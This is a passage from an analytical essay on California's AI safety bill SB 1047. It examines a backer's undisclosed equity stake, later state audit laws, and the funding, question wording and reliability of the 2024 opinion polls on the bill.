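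The strongest criticism is about timing. While Gray Swan was in stealth, outsiders were unlikely to discover the connection, so it was up to Hendrycks to disclose it. He could have told the committee on July 2, or given up the shares before he testified. He gave them up nine days after the launch, when critics had already found out. Neither the company's statement nor the replies Gorrell quoted explain the delay or say whether Wiener knew.

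### The $20 million figure

Some of Hendrycks's defenders have overstated what he gave up. After the veto, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks "gave away ~$20 million in AI company equity" after trolls used it to accuse him of a conflict of interest. Readers questioned this, and Alexander added in a footnote that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount". The $20 million was equity in xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down.

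So the figure isn't an estimate of what he gave up in July 2024, and its only stated basis is Hendrycks's own account. If he did refuse that much equity in xAI, it's hard to believe he helped write a law for the sake of a much smaller holding. The refusal also avoided a different conflict of interest, since the bill would probably have covered xAI.

### Gray Swan and audit laws since the veto

Gray Swan later worked with the kind of company that SB 1047 would have regulated. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it used a benchmark that Gray Swan had developed and run to report how well the model resisted prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. This supports Gray Swan's claim that its business didn't depend on the bill. It also suggests that Gorrell was right to think the largest developers would want what Gray Swan sold.

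California still doesn't require audits of the kind SB 1047 proposed. Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, included outside audits at one point. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments that would carry out a working group's recommendations on third-party assessments. But legislators removed the audits before SB 53 became law that September. The law relies mainly on what developers publish and report about themselves.

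In 2026, Illinois adopted an AI safety law that added independent audits to the approach of earlier state laws, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). From January 1, 2028, large developers there must hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance" (DLA Piper, 2026), the same phrase SB 1047 used. The Illinois audit checks compliance with the law's section on developers' safety frameworks, which makes it close to the PwC-style audit that Hendrycks described. Illinois adopted it about two years after he announced that he was giving up his shares, so the idea evidently appeals to legislators for reasons unrelated to his finances.

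## What the polls asked, who paid for them and what they found

Supporters of SB 1047 often pointed to polls in which most Californians backed it. Only one 2024 poll found more people against the bill than for it, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had commissioned that poll. Each side's polls drew complaints about leading questions.

The Action Fund commissioned the first poll in May, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which found 77% in favour, including 55% strongly in favour. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants stricter AI regulation, then ran three polls over the summer. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the July questions and answers, its *Poll* covers early August, and The American Prospect reported the late August result. Rosenblatt (2024) wrote up the Chamber's poll in *California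 Statewide Survey regarding AI* for Bold Decision, which conducted it.

Two more polls followed in September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk. AIPI wrote one with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The other was national and appears in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

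The figures in brackets are net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against.

| Commissioned by | Pollster | Date (2024) | Sample | What the question described | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Fund | David Binder Research | May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters | Safety tests and safeguards against catastrophe; no opposing argument | 77% for |
| AIPI | AIPI | July 9 | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm; arguments from both sides | 59–20 (+39) |
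| AIPI | AIPI | August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters | The bill "as currently written" | 65–25 (+40) |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Bold Decision | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | A new state agency, fines on small startups, companies leaving; no supporting argument | 28–46 (−18) |
| AIPI | AIPI | Late August | Californians | Safety tests and liability, opening as in July | 70% for |
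| Economic Security Project Action | YouGov | September 11–13 | 1,136 voters nationwide | Much the same description as Binder's | 80% want Newsom to sign |
| AIPI, with Ball | AIPI | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | Audits, certification, a state board and lawsuits; arguments from both sides | 62–25 (+37) |

Support in AIPI's polls rose from 59% to 70% over the summer, but the bill may not have been winning people over, because opposition also rose between July and early August and net support hardly changed. YouGov polled voters nationwide, so its result can't show what Californians thought. Economic Security Project Action also cited a Latino Community Foundation poll in which 75% of the state's Latino voters backed the bill, but the foundation itself supported the bill.

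### AIPI's money and aims

AIPI's announcements of its July, early August and September polls name no outside funder, and who paid for them isn't publicly known. The known funding is from slightly later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $142,000 from Jaan Tallinn for AIPI in the second half of 2024, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists another $1,635,000. AIPI's fundraising appeal for 2026, *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI Preparedness, Polling and Education*, also mentions individual donors and gives the year's budget as $3.87 million, about a quarter of it for polling, research and events.

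So AIPI came to rely heavily on the Action Fund's main known donor. The 2024 grant may have arrived too late to pay for any of the SB 1047 polls.

AIPI was not a neutral pollster. It surveyed 1,105 Californians in October 2023 with Encode Justice, according to AIPI's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage* (2023), and Encode Justice later became one of the bill's sponsors. AIPI says it wants to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to build relationships with lawmakers through polling. Its public relations firm, Slingshot, describes regularly offering the polls to widely read publications as exclusives in *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute*. But a group with an agenda can still ask fair questions, so the wording of the polls matters more than who funded them.

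### The July question and the Chamber's question

In its July question, AIPI told respondents that SB 1047 would require companies developing advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and would make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm "and they did not take appropriate precautions". It then told them that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents expected the bill to create red tape, drive companies out of the state, and hurt small and open-source developers most.

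Some of the question's wording favours the bill. Hardly anyone thinks a company should escape liability after causing a catastrophe through carelessness, so the phrase "appropriate precautions" makes the bill hard to oppose. The question also described opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which makes the opponents sound a bit unreasonable, and it left out the audits and the new state office. But it gave opponents about as much space as supporters, and it didn't rebut their point about small developers by mentioning the bill's $100 million threshold.

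The Chamber's question was much more one-sided. It described a state agency that would "determine how AI models can be developed", "small startup companies" paying tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and "burdensome regulations" that could drive investment and jobs away. It included nothing about safety tests or any danger from AI, and no argument from supporters. Just before this question, the survey told respondents that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years.

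The phrase about small startups was the most misleading, because few small companies would have reached the bill's cost threshold. The reference to an agency was at least partly accurate. When Bold Decision was interviewing, the bill would still have created a Frontier Model Division, but that office wouldn't have decided how companies could build their models. Wiener removed the division from the bill on August 15.

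Wiener called the Chamber's question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Strictly speaking, a push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey and spread to large numbers of voters, whereas Bold Decision ran a real survey with a leading question. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill, and highlighted the text on financial penalties. The magazine also quoted an unnamed Democratic strategist with no ties to the bill, who called the Chamber's question "really badly biased" and AIPI's "a much fairer question". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action pointed out that even the Chamber's wording hadn't produced a majority against the bill.

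The complaint about the supporters' polls is known mostly from second-hand accounts. AIPI acknowledged that the joint poll came "after criticism of past public opinion research", without saying who had made the criticism or what it was. The Binder poll deserved criticism more than AIPI's did, because its question described tests, safeguards and enforcement by the attorney general but gave no reason why anyone might object. YouGov's question for Economic Security Project Action had the same fault.

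The Chamber's poll began four days after AIPI's early August poll, yet net support differed by 58 points. Opinion can't have moved that far in under a week, so most of the gap must come from the questions.

### What happened when an opponent helped write the questions

Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, and Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, wrote the questions together. AIPI ran the survey and announced the results.

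Their first question described more of the bill's burdens than the July one had: safety protocols, audits, certificates of compliance, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It first gave the opponents' argument, in a form closer to Ball's own thinking, that SB 1047 could concentrate power within the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition and even for safety research. It then gave supporters' fears of cyberattacks and biological weapons. The bill was favoured by 62% of respondents and opposed by 25%, with majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans in favour.

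Net support was therefore +37, compared with +39 in July. Given AIPI's published margins of error, chance alone could shift the difference between those figures by about ten points either way, so they are effectively the same. This is good evidence that AIPI's July question hadn't inflated support by much. It isn't conclusive, because by then Wiener had amended the bill, the legislature had passed it, and Pelosi and Musk had taken opposite sides. Those events could have raised support while a tougher question lowered it.

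AIPI's July and early August polls and its joint poll with Ball all asked people which side's arguments they agreed with more. When AIPI wrote the arguments alone, supporters led 57% to 16% in July and 70% to 16% in early August. When Ball helped write them, the lead fell to 54% to 28%. The joint version added the opponents' arguments that legislation should deal with current harms and that long-term risks were a matter for the federal government. AIPI's earlier polls probably described the bill fairly enough but made the case against it look weaker than it was.

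A third question in the joint poll listed the bill's supporters and opponents. The supporters included most of the legislature, the Los Angeles Times, Hinton, Bengio, Musk and the SEIU. The opponents included Pelosi, San Francisco mayor London Breed, academic and civil society groups, and many startups and investors. The bill's lead among respondents shrank to 15 points, 48% to 33%.

Most of that last drop seems to have come from Democrats. Their net agreement with the supporters fell from +37 on the arguments alone to +18 once they saw the names, while Republicans' fell from +11 to +9. This may be because the names included prominent Democrats on one side and Musk on the other, and *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of AI policymaking, points to growing partisan divides on AI governance. But along with the names, the question appears to have given further arguments, including that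 vague and extensive rules would hurt startups.

The first question asked whether people supported the bill, and the others asked which side they agreed with more. Someone could find the opponents more persuasive and still want the bill to pass, so the fall from +37 to +15 doesn't mean that 22% of voters changed their minds about the bill. Between the first question and the third, the supporters' share fell by about 14 points, the opponents' share rose by 8, and the share who weren't sure rose by about 6.

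The joint poll's first question didn't mention lost jobs or companies leaving California, which may well worry an ordinary voter more than the future of open-source AI. Ball and the Chamber had different objections to the bill, so his involvement didn't mean the poll tested all of them.

### How much an answer to a pollster is worth

In AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, Colson said the July results showed a "decisive public mandate", and in August he called the mandate "undeniable". But respondents' agreement with a paragraph they had just read is not enough to establish a mandate.

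People will give opinions on laws they know nothing about. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

The SB 1047 polls gave people more information than that, because they described what the bill would do. Respondents could judge the description by views they already held, such as the distrust of technology companies that 66% expressed in the Binder poll. But some of AIPI's questions were about details that most people couldn't have considered. In early August, 69% said that whistleblower protections should be broad and cover contractors, and 17% preferred a narrower version, but it's hard to believe that 86% of California voters had a settled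 view on this.

There seems to be no public figure for how many Californians had heard of SB 1047. AIPI didn't ask about this in its July poll. The Chamber's survey found that 87% of respondents had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but they could have heard about ChatGPT rather than the bill.

AIPI's own July poll suggests that much of the support was shallow. Although 59% supported the bill, only 47% said their representatives should vote for it, and 38% weren't sure. 47% said a representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, while 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that person and 16% more likely to vote against. AIPI described AI as "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

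Results on who should regulate AI varied just as much. The Chamber's respondents were given a simple choice, and 51% preferred the federal level while 25% preferred the state. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34% thought only the federal government should act. These answers are compatible, since someone can prefer a federal law and still want a state one while waiting for it.

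Pollsters can better measure opinion on unfamiliar policies by briefing people first. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) did this in an AI survey that took about 20 minutes and gave background and arguments for and against each policy. Even this method shows only what people would think after a briefing, and gives little evidence of what they would raise with a legislator unprompted.

The accusation is partly about where the demand for SB 1047 came from. People express demand without being asked, by writing to a legislator, joining a campaign or changing their vote over an issue. The polls are good evidence that most Californians would have accepted the bill, and strong evidence against the idea that the public was hostile to it, but they can't show that many Californians had asked for it.

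### Opinion since the veto

Later polls by organisations with no stake in SB 1047 found similar agreement. Carnegie California (2025) surveyed 1,601 adults in the state through YouGov in June and July 2025. Californians wanted the government to make AI companies test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm, requirements close to the core of SB 1047. The partisan divide was small. Carnegie had some connection to the wider debate, since Newsom had said after the veto that he would work with its parent organisation on AI policy, but it had no reason to vindicate a bill he had rejected.

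National polls are less specific, and it is easier to agree that an industry needs more rules than to agree on a particular set of them. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours regulation, lists a September 2024 YouGov poll in which 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points in a year. It also lists an April 2025 Noble Predictive Insights poll in which 64% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI.

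Opponents of regulation still object to how advocates use polls. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), published by the technology think tank ITIF, accuses Blue Rose Research of building a survey on "leading questions and false choices" to find messages that would help Democrats. But ITIF accepts that people's anxieties about AI are not manufactured.

In 2024 Brian Chau wrote in From the New World that the public was "rapidly moving against" the people behind SB 1047. If anything, the public has since moved closer to their view of AI risk. By September 2026, a Politico poll had found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, Forlini reported.

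*The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that most Americans support robust AI regulation and are willing to vote against candidates over the issue. The institute has campaigned against federal attempts to override state AI laws, though it says it tried to word every question neutrally. Respondents may not vote the way they tell pollsters they will, and a rise in concern by 2026 is poor evidence of what voters were demanding in 2024.
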